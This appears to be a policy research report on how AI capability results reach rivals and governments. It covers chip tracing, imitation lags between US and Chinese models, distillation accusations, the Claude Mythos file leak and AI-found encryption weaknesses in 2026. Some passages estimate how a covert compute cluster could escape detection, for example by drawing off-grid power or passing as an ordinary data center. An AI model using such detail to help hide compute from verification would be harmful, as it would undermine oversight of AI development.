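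*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that observers checking compliance with an AI treaty could use satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones that detect heat, as well as public statements by data center suppliers, news reports, and social media posts about construction. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds financial records of chip rentals and hiring. Suppliers also spread news in the steel industry that von Hippel studied, where equipment salesmen visiting a plant quickly spotted modifications and told other customers.

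Outsiders can also use chip sales to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), they can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the company that owns them. Much of the remaining 4.5 million is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million unaccounted for as a rough upper limit. If each of those chips used as much power as an H100, a cluster containing all of them would draw about 1,300 megawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. A very large site's power use is therefore likely to expose it before a chip count does.

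Smaller sites are much harder to find. At the same rate, 10,000 H100s need only 13 megawatts. Such a cluster could pass for an ordinary data center, since about 500 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, according to a 2023 estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, but that observers could not completely rule it out. A state could also power a site without using the grid, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. Smuggling makes ownership records less reliable, and prosecutors in Taiwan have detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation.

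Even a perfect count of chips would leave out most of what governments want to know. A data center looks much the same from above whether it is training a new model, running experiments or answering customers' questions. Someone watching OpenAI's buildings in the summer of 2026 could not have told when GPT-6 replaced GPT-5.6. A model's abilities also depend on training methods, such as the later training stages behind GPT-5.2, and a count of chips would not have revealed those methods or what they achieved.

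Unlike every other route, outside observation can begin before a result exists, because companies plan and build large data centers long before they train models in them. In the invented example, a foreign government could have seen in 2026 that Alder was building a site large enough to train a frontier model, and estimated roughly when a large training run might start. It would still have known nothing about the water plant on February 1, 2027, when Alder's testers found out.

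Hiring records can suggest that a company is building up a team in, say, robotics, but the company may be hiring because its work there is going badly.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Time to reach an outsider | Reliability | What the outsider usually learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk between engineers | Unknown in AI | Good for routine know-how | Fixes for common problems |
| Press reports | Days in the Weng case | Varies with the source | Plans, staff moves, names of models |
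| Accidental exposure | Hours for the Claude Code files | High, because the material is authentic | Whatever was in the files |
| Staff movement | During interviews, or up to a year after resignation | High for work the person did | Methods, failed experiments, internal results |
| Theft | Unknown; 22 months until the public heard of Ding's | High if the files are complete | Potentially everything, including parameters |
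| Outside observation | Before training begins | Good for large sites, poor for small ones | Scale and location |

No route in the table is fast, dependable and detailed at the same time. The quickest public cases involved journalists and mistakes, so rivals could not choose what they learned. Rivals can seek specific information by recruiting staff or stealing files, but recruitment can take many months, and a theft may fail. An outsider can often fill gaps by combining routes. For example, a government that has seen a company's huge new data center in satellite images has reason to take a rumor about the company's latest model more seriously.

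None of the dated AI cases shows a rival government learning of a specific capability result before the developer announced it, with the partial exception of Mythos, which anyone could read about in the press. Some information did get out far faster than Mansfield's 12 to 18 months, but the comparison is loose. His figures are averages over many firms' secrets, including ones that took years to spread, while the AI cases are the few that attracted attention.

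### Public and classified evidence

The public evidence consists of court files, company statements, press reports, online job profiles, satellite pictures and records of chip sales and power contracts. Nearly all of it concerns inputs, people and accidents. Evidence on whether governments know about each other's unreleased models would mostly be classified, including intercepted messages, informants' reports and files copied from a developer's network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that governments already use signals intelligence, the interception of communications, and could aim it at AI developers, data centers and chip makers.

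This makes it hard to estimate how late a rival government learns of a result. *How to Catch a GPU* finds it difficult to judge from public information how small a data center the agencies could detect, and data centers are easier to find than test results. A government could learn of a result within days if it has a source inside the developer, but otherwise it might have to wait for the release.

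Secret information can arrive early and still be wrong. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* compares the search for covert AI projects with past efforts to find covert weapons programs, citing a 2004 British official review. That review examined the intelligence behind claims about Iraq's weapons and found that the government had relied on it more than its quality justified. A report that a rival has a dangerous new model would be even harder to check, because satellites cannot photograph a model's abilities and the rival is unlikely to let anyone test it.

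## How long rivals take to match a result

A rival that hears of a result still has to build a model that can do the same thing. In the invented example, Birch matched Alder's water-plant result 25 weeks after learning of it. News shortens this work because the rival learns that the goal can be reached, and the announcement may contain hints about the method. Once the developer releases the model, the rival can also study and copy its output.

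Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, model the first of these effects. Two firms race through two stages of research without knowing whether the first stage can be solved at all. Each firm starts out believing that it is solvable with probability α. If it is, each firm solves it at an average rate H. After a time t in which neither has announced a success, the probability has fallen to

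αe^(−2Ht) / (αe^(−2Ht) + 1 − α).

The 2 is there because each firm takes account of the other's silence as well as its own failure. Suppose both firms start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the stage is solvable, and a solvable stage takes one firm a year on average. After six months with no solution from either, they put the chance at 27%. If one firm then announces a solution, the other's estimate rises to 100%, and it carries on even if it was about to give up.

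In the model's equilibrium, a firm that succeeds early announces its solution to claim the reward, but one that succeeds late keeps quiet because its rival may soon quit. The rival therefore doesn't get the news when it would help most. The model overstates this help in one respect, because it assumes that an announcement reveals the solution, whereas AI developers can announce what a system does without explaining how they built it.

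### o1 and R1

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first of the reasoning models. DeepSeek released its own, R1, 130 days later.

| Date | Event | Days since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 0 |
| November 20, 2024 | DeepSeek puts a preview of its reasoning model online | 69 |
| December 5, 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 | 84 |
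| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1's parameters and a paper on how it trained the model | 130 |
| January 27, 2025 | President Trump comments on DeepSeek | 137 |

DeepSeek could have had some warning from a July 2024 Reuters report that OpenAI was working on reasoning under the code name Strawberry. When OpenAI announced o1-preview that September, it disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It also published charts showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more computing time per answer. It kept the details of the training secret and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek therefore had evidence that the approach worked and a broad hint about the method. It was also well prepared, because in February 2024 it had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for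 R1.

Whether R1 matched OpenAI's result depends on the test. On an index that combines many benchmarks, compiled by the research organization Epoch AI, R1 scores 139.7, above o1-preview (135.8) but below the full o1 (142.7). The first Chinese model to score above o1 on the index was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 released on July 25, 2025, almost eight months after o1. Even by then, no open model had caught up with o1 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks, according to the forum post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. The true imitation lags are longer than any of these periods, because OpenAI had its result for an unknown time before it released o1-preview.

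Officials in Washington reacted publicly a week after R1 came out. On January 27, the day Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, Trump called DeepSeek's progress a "wake-up call" for American industry. The next day his AI adviser, David Sacks, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. According to the policy journal Just Security, many people called the release a Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

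Trump spoke about DeepSeek on January 27, 68 days after the company launched a preview model in November and claimed that it matched o1-preview on mathematics tests. Some agencies may have been following DeepSeek without commenting, so January 27 is only the latest date by which the US government knew.

### Distillation

To distill a rival's model, a company sends it many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. It can also ask the stronger model to grade its own model's work. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions for customers, but copying a competitor's model this way without permission is disputed.

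Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges each, few enough that an account could pass for a busy ordinary customer over several months.

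AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* (2026) lists more than 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the company most often accused, accounted for about 1% of the total. It focused on Claude's reasoning, while MiniMax focused on its ability to write software and use tools.

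OpenAI made a similar complaint that month, telling the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest model outputs, Just Security reports. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes new threats from the US administration in July over alleged theft of intellectual property. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation.

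These reports are good evidence that companies distill each other's models, but poor evidence of how much they gain from it. Anthropic's count of exchanges measures effort, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in the outcome. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) looked for a sudden acceleration in Chinese models' scores as a possible sign that large-scale distillation had begun. Chinese companies began to improve faster than American ones between August and October 2025, and were still doing so in July 2026. Scaling01 did not consider this a particularly good estimate, because catching up may be easier than leading and companies may train specifically for popular benchmarks.

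Distillation can shorten the imitation lag for a model on sale, but it cannot help with one that the developer keeps inside the company.

### Turning index points into months

Epoch AI's index gives each model the ability estimate that best explains all its benchmark scores. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. The models don't all need to have been tested on the same benchmarks.

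CAISI uses a simpler version of this method, in which a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

To turn points into time, one needs to know how fast the best score is rising. Epoch found that it had risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The conversion is then

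months behind = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year.

Since reasoning models arrived, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, so a gap of 5 points is about 4.3 months of progress. Before then, it rose by 6 points a year, and the same gap would have meant 10 months.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 at its release on July 16, 2026, when the best released model, Claude Fable 5, stood at 162.5. The 5.2-point difference converts to a lag of 4.4 months. Release dates give the same lag, since OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, the first American model to pass K3's score, on March 5, 133 days before K3. But Epoch's 90% range for K3's score is 154.7 to 159.7, so the lag could be anywhere from 2.4 to 6.6 months, even if Fable 5's score is exact.

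Both calculations measure how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level. The imitation lag for the leader's newest model is how long the rival will take to match it, and the two are equal only if the rival improves as fast as the leader did. Scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview around March 7, 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it on April 7. Projections for Moonshot and the Chinese developer Z.ai separately gave just under nine months. All of these projections assume that existing trends continue.

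### Estimates from 2026

Epoch AI's main estimate is that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It compared the models on many resampled versions of the benchmark data and counted the open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of them. Requiring the open model's central score to be higher would raise the estimate to six months. The average score gap over the same period was 8 points, which converts to almost seven months at 14 points a year.

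Epoch found that Chinese models of all kinds have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The lag also varies by company. Moonshot and DeepSeek released flagship models four days apart in April 2026, but on Epoch's index Moonshot's K2.6 was five months behind and DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight and a half months behind, close to CAISI's estimate of eight.

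UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures hacking ability with 70 short tasks, which each model attempts five times, and with simulated company networks. One network requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks and an almost seven-month-old one on the 32-step attack. UK AISI trusts the second figure less because it has fewer networks than tasks. Open models had been 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. The institute cautioned that open models might not repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

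The newest estimate suggests that rivals had not closed the gap by autumn. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 16 finding that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier on hacking. Epoch's tests differ from those used for the earlier estimate, so this doesn't prove that the gap widened again. A model that far behind can still do damage. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

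| Estimate by | Model | Compared on | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight, January to May 2026 | General index | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
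| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Commentators disagreed most about how far Kimi K3 trailed US models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages, and that policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a US lead of six to 12 months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that K3 was at least four months behind and most likely six.

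Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was strong at both. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, on which K3 beat Fable 5 in 12, included no tests of hacking or biology. K3 was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking. For an official protecting a power grid, that result matters more than the web pages K3 builds.

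### What the months leave out

All of these estimates compare released models, and Epoch notes that leading companies do not always release their best ones. The correction is simple arithmetic:

lag between internal models = gap between releases + leader's deployment lag − rival's deployment lag.

If the leader had used its model internally for three months before release and Moonshot had used K3 internally for one, K3's published gap of 4.4 months would become 6.4. If Moonshot had held its model longer than the leader held its own, the real gap would be shorter than the published one. Neither company has published the dates needed to calculate the real gap.

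Scaling01 thinks the American companies were holding back their strongest models in July, which made K3 look closer than it was. This assumes that OpenAI had finished training GPT-6, which was at least partly premature, because OpenAI was still running training experiments on models of that class in mid-August. The general point still holds, because GPT-6 Astra came out about seven weeks after K3 and could not be included in a July comparison.

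Public benchmarks also seem to understate how far followers lag, since *How far behind are open models* finds longer lags on private tests. It cautions that some of the difference may arise because testers ran open models through outside services that degraded their performance. Index scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run, so two countries with equally good models are far from equal if one has ten times as many chips.

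### Arriving separately

Rivals sometimes reach the same result without any news passing between them. They read the same papers, buy similar chips and hire from the same pool of researchers, so an idea can become practical for several companies at about the same time. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in internet encryption.

Dates alone rarely show whether a rival copied a result or reached it independently. Song and Zhao assume that success arrives at random at a constant rate. Under that assumption, a company that needed six months on average working alone, about what Rethink Priorities estimated for the discovery behind GPT-3, would have a 51% chance of succeeding within the 130 days between o1-preview and R1. R1's timing is therefore unsurprising even if DeepSeek learned nothing from o1-preview. DeepSeek's earlier work on reinforcement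 learning also supports independent discovery. The evidence against it is that no rival had released a comparable reasoning model before o1-preview, and several did within six months afterward. The most likely explanation combines the two, with OpenAI's release persuading DeepSeek to commit to a method it already had the tools to try.

The evidence for parallel work is stronger among American companies. On Epoch's index, Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, and OpenAI took it back with GPT-5.2 Pro 23 days later. OpenAI could hardly have planned, trained and tested a new model in that time, so most of the work must have begun before Google's release. Earlier that year, OpenAI had overtaken Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16 days with o3, a model it had announced three months before Google's came out.

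Chinese companies have never led the index, and their lags of four months or more are long enough for them to learn from a release. But the same pattern would appear if they worked independently with fewer chips. A developer that keeps a result secret may therefore gain a lot of time on one rival and almost none on another, but its government learns of the result later in both cases.

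## Two cases traced by date: Claude Mythos and the encryption weaknesses of 2026

Enough dates are public to trace how news of two results from 2026 passed from one group of people to the next. Outsiders first heard of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability because Anthropic had left a draft announcement where anyone could read it. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the encryption weaknesses more deliberately, reporting them privately to the US government and then consulting officials about what to tell the public and when.

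| Date (2026) | Who learned | What they learned | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff | How an early version of Mythos Preview performed in their own work | Internal use |
| By March 26 | Some customers | The same, in theirs | Invitation to test |
| March 26 | The public and rivals | The model existed, and Anthropic thought it far ahead at hacking | Exposed files, reported by *Fortune* |
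| Before release | UK AISI | Results of its own tests | Voluntary access |
| April 7 | The public | Detailed test results | Announcement and system card |
| April 7 | About 50 organizations | What the model found in their software | Restricted access |
| June 2 | About 150 more organizations | The same | Wider restricted access |
| Summer | The NSA and CAISI | AI was progressing unexpectedly fast on the mathematics of encryption | Private talks |
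| Withheld | OpenAI and Anthropic | Weaknesses in encryption now in use | Tests of unreleased models |
| December 2 | The public | AI companies had found such weaknesses | US government statements |
| By December 3 | Britain's cybersecurity agency | The discovery was real | Classified US briefing |
| December 3 | The public | OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly made it | *Financial Times* |
| December 5 | The public | Confirmation from both companies | Joint statement |

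### Mythos and the open file store

By late March, Anthropic had finished training Mythos Preview and was letting "early access customers" test it. The company has not disclosed when the testing began. If these customers got the model no earlier than Anthropic's staff did, they were at most 30 days ahead of the public.

News of the model got out because the software behind Anthropic's website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*). Nearly 3,000 unpublished files were open without a login to anyone who knew how to request them. Many were unused images and logos, but one was a draft of the post announcing the model. *Fortune* told Anthropic about the files on Thursday, March 26. The company closed public access to them that day, and *Fortune* published its story at about 10:25 that night.

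It is not publicly known how long the files had been open. A rival company or an intelligence service that regularly searched Anthropic's website could have read the draft before any journalist did. Nolan notes that AI coding tools make this kind of search much easier.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that the leaked draft described a model larger than Anthropic's Opus series, with dramatically higher scores on programming, academic reasoning and hacking. Anthropic wrote that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The company expected later models to exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could respond, so it planned to give defenders early access. The model was expensive to run and not ready for general release.

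Anthropic confirmed the main point the same day, calling the model "a step change" and the most capable it had built. Within hours, outsiders knew that the model existed and that its developer thought it exceptional. They could not check that opinion, and the passages *Fortune* quoted contained no scores and nothing about how Anthropic had trained the model.

The files also described a private retreat in England where the chief executives of large European companies would try out unreleased Claude capabilities. If Anthropic went ahead with the demonstration, those executives may have seen what a new model could do before their own governments did.

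### From 50 partners to 200

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 12 days after the leak. The draft included a publication date, but *Fortune* did not report it, so it is unclear whether the leak changed the schedule. Anthropic followed the plan in the draft. In its announcement of Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in important software, Anthropic (2026) named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

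Google could therefore use a competitor's most advanced model while the public could only read about it. The access was for defensive work and would not have shown Google how Anthropic trained the model. But Google's engineers could check the hacking claims themselves, which other rivals could not.

There is much less public evidence about when governments and banks heard. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, so at least one bank knew by April 7. UK AISI tested the model before release, but the date it got access is not public. Anthropic said in June that it had worked closely with the US government for several weeks, so some of that contact was in the spring, but it did not say when the first briefing took place. The US government's information lag for Mythos is therefore unknown.

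Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated June 2, announced access for about 150 more organizations. By then the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, roughly 200 each. The new organizations had waited eight weeks longer for the same tool. They had still benefited in the meantime, because when a partner fixes a flaw in shared software, everyone who installs the update gets the fix. But flaws in their own private code would have remained until they could search for them.

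Fable 5, without the hacking ability, followed on June 9, nine weeks after the announcement. Three days later, the US export directive cut off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic has since replaced the single program with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for.

### What the companies found in the encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that no known method can solve in a reasonable time. A weakness in the mathematics is harder to deal with than the flaws Mythos Preview found, because no software update can remove it and users have to switch to a different method. For most of them, that means post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, for which NIST has published standards.

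In their joint statement of December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that their researchers had separately found encryption weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and that the companies had "promptly" reported them to the US government. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so it is impossible to calculate how long the news took to reach the government. Press reports give some idea of how long the government knew before the public did.

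*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives the earliest date, tracing the private talks to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China could steal it.

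Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October and that Google's had almost stopped in November. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

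If Anthropic paused at the NSA's request, the agency was worried by October 31 at the latest, 32 days before it warned the public. If we count from the end of summer, its lead over the public would be at least ten weeks. But at that stage the companies may have been describing general progress, before they had found the particular weaknesses.

### Did the research stop?

*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the *New York Times* account of the request. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said the NSA asked both companies to halt the research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. As of December 4, neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied this.

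Reports differ on whether the companies complied. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had paused, while Reuters reported on December 6 that all three had. AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), wrote that the joint statement apparently confirmed that tests were continuing. The companies had written that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. These accounts are compatible if the companies stopped developing attacks but still checked what each new model could do.

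Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering stricter rules that would require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work, limit commercial customers' use of AI to find weaknesses in encryption, and give the NSA a first look at significant findings. The last of these would require companies to report findings to the government, as they did voluntarily this year. It is uncertain whether the proposals will become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

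The NSA may already learn more than the public arrangements suggest. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than is publicly known and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Executive Order 14409, as published, provides only for voluntary access.

### Three days of warnings

On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint notice that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called them "a significant threat" and urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" the change to post-quantum methods. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found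 Have Always* (2026).

Both can be true if the danger is mainly to information that has to stay secret for years. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes how intelligence agencies collect encrypted data they can't yet read and keep it in case they can decrypt it later. The names of a government's informants might still be of interest in 2032, unlike this week's online shopping. Changing encryption methods protects only messages sent afterward, so every month of delay adds to what a foreign agency may eventually read.

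The warning was also easy to confuse with other news. On November 30, Anthropic had published four papers on a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported on December 2 that it was unclear whether the agencies meant this research. The agencies did not mean it, and their warning concerned the old methods, while the papers lowered confidence in the new ones. A network operator who confused the two might have put off the change that the NSA was asking for.

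The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery concerned algorithms currently in use and was separate from Anthropic's papers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him as calling it "new" and "valid". The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made it. The date of the US briefing is not public, so Britain may have known for anywhere from a day to months.

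The *Financial Times* reported on December 3 that private findings by OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the NSA's warning. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the joint statement confirmed this two days later. The White House promoted the statement the same day, along with one from the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the coordination as an attempt to avoid repeating the confusion of the previous days, and quotes one US official as saying that "people don't need to hoard food."

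### Deadlines for the change

Organizations' plans for changing their encryption give some indication of how seriously they take the discovery.

| Who | Planned completion |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
| Cloudflare, an internet services company | 2027 |
| US government, most important systems | 2030 for methods that protect keys, 2031 for digital signatures |
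| Britain, highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |
| US and British governments, everything else | 2035 |

OpenAI and Anthropic had expected their own change to take several more years. They now plan to finish about three years before the most important US and British systems have to. Because the two companies know the weaknesses better than almost anyone, a worried security officer might learn more from that date than from the reassurances.

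This signal is imperfect, however, because an AI company can change its own systems much faster than a government can replace old equipment in thousands of offices, and both companies benefit from looking careful. The British government kept its timetable after learning of the discovery. According to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, Whitehouse considered the timetable sufficient to manage the risk, although he wanted organizations that could move faster to do so. About 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

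### Pricing an unnamed weakness

Investors had to judge the news without knowing which algorithms it concerned. Bitcoin closed near $59,600 on December 1, the day before the official warnings. It had fallen to about $43,300 just before the companies' statement on December 5, rose to almost $44,700 within three minutes, and was back near $43,200 by mid-afternoon, about 28% below the December 1 close. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply the same week.

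Bitcoin was especially exposed to doubt because its owners authorize payments with digital signatures based on elliptic curves, and neither the government nor the companies has said whether the findings affect that branch of mathematics. The *Financial Times* had reported on December 3 that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard that protects websites and online banking. This was useful to banks but of little help to Bitcoin owners, whose signatures don't use RSA. In its new guidance, the NSA also told government operators to remove several unapproved methods, including some that cryptocurrencies use. The NSA did not claim that AI had weakened any of them, but a nervous investor could easily have read the guidance that way.

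The warnings caused only part of the fall. Rumors were already circulating online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher and that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a famous problem with implications for encryption. Officials and companies refused to name the algorithms, which made these rumors hard to disprove.

### Who gained time

The Mythos leak reached the public and Anthropic's rivals at about the same hour, 12 days before the announcement. Few defenders could have done much in that time, because the leaked draft did not identify any particular flaw to fix and they could not use the model to look for one. Rivals may have gained more, since they could start planning a response. The restricted release helped defenders more than the leak did, because it gave about 50 organizations a working tool weeks before most others.

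The US government gained most from the handling of the encryption discovery. It had at least a month, and perhaps much longer, to study the problem and prepare its guidance. OpenAI and Anthropic could start planning their changes before the rest of the industry knew there was a reason to hurry. Ordinary companies that run their own servers heard on December 2 and still don't know whether their encryption methods are affected.

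Nobody fully controlled the disclosure either. The Information reported OpenAI's pause on November 30, two days before the official warning, and newspapers had connected the warning to both companies by December 3. The NSA also issued its warning sooner than the companies expected, according to VandeHei. By this account, the secret held for months while officials and companies talked privately. Most of the story then became public in less than a week.

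Officials could reasonably argue that an earlier public warning would have caused the same alarm with less guidance ready, while a later one would have left more data exposed. The public cannot judge whether officials chose the right date because it does not know when the companies made the discoveries or how easily someone else could repeat them.

### What a partial warning tells a rival

Wiener argued that knowing a problem has a solution puts a scientist about halfway to it. The December statements gave foreign code-breakers this knowledge and several clues. AI models found the weaknesses, which lie in the underlying mathematics. Two companies found them separately, which suggests the discovery did not depend on one laboratory's special technique. The companies also said the weaknesses are not in NIST's post-quantum standards.

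An invented example shows how much such clues can be worth. Suppose a foreign agency is considering five encryption methods and gives each a 10% chance, independently, of having a weakness that current AI could find. If it learns only that at least one of the five is weak, its estimate for each becomes

p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)^n),

where p is the original 10% and n is the number of candidates. With five candidates this comes to 24%. If the agency then learns that two of the five are unaffected, the estimate for each of the remaining three rises to 37%. Naming the weak method would raise it to 100%, so even a vague warning can supply a useful share of the information that its authors hold back.

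A foreign agency can also act on the warning without finding the weakness. It can move its government to safer encryption methods, as the NSA's guidance advises Americans to do, or collect more encrypted foreign traffic before other countries finish switching. The agency also learns from any call for defenders to hurry that its opportunity is closing.

OpenAI and Anthropic expect others to find such weaknesses, pointing out that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". If they are right, rivals learned little from the warning that they would not have found themselves, and keeping quiet would mainly have hurt defenders. Intelligence officials were more worried that China would steal the work. The companies have since restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, which reduces the risk of theft but does not slow a rival working independently.

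## How a delay changes warning time

The US government knew about the encryption weaknesses at least a month before the public did. Whether such a head start helps depends on how soon the new ability can do harm and how long the government needs to prepare.

### Warning time and margin

Suppose a capability can affect an outsider h weeks after the result, and the outsider learns of it after l weeks. The outsider's warning time is

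W = h − l.

If it needs r weeks to prepare, its margin is W − r. With a positive margin it is ready in time.

In the invented example, Birch's model passes the water-plant test 35 weeks after Alder's result of February 1. If Alder's safeguards stop criminals from misusing its model, but Birch releases its own without safeguards the day it passes, h is 35 weeks for every water company. The table compares two responses: taking a country's water plants off the internet, which needs 26 weeks, and replacing their control equipment, which needs three years (156 weeks).

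| Who learns | Lag (weeks) | Warning time (weeks) | Margin for disconnecting | Margin for replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home government | 2 | 33 | +7 | −123 |
| Allied government | 8 | 27 | +1 | −129 |
| Everyone else, at release | 10 | 25 | −1 | −131 |

The ally finishes disconnecting its plants a week before criminals can attack them. A country that hears two weeks later, from the public announcement, finishes a week too late. Even a briefing on February 1 would leave the home government 121 weeks short of the time it needs for the replacement program. Cutting the lag from ten weeks to two changes the outcome only for responses that take between 25 and 33 weeks.

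Preparation can usually be done in part, though. A country that replaced equipment at a steady pace would have covered 21% of its plants by October if it heard after two weeks, and 16% if it heard after ten. Starting with the largest plants would make the extra eight weeks more valuable. Changing a government's encryption is similarly gradual, and the United States and Britain plan to finish by 2035.

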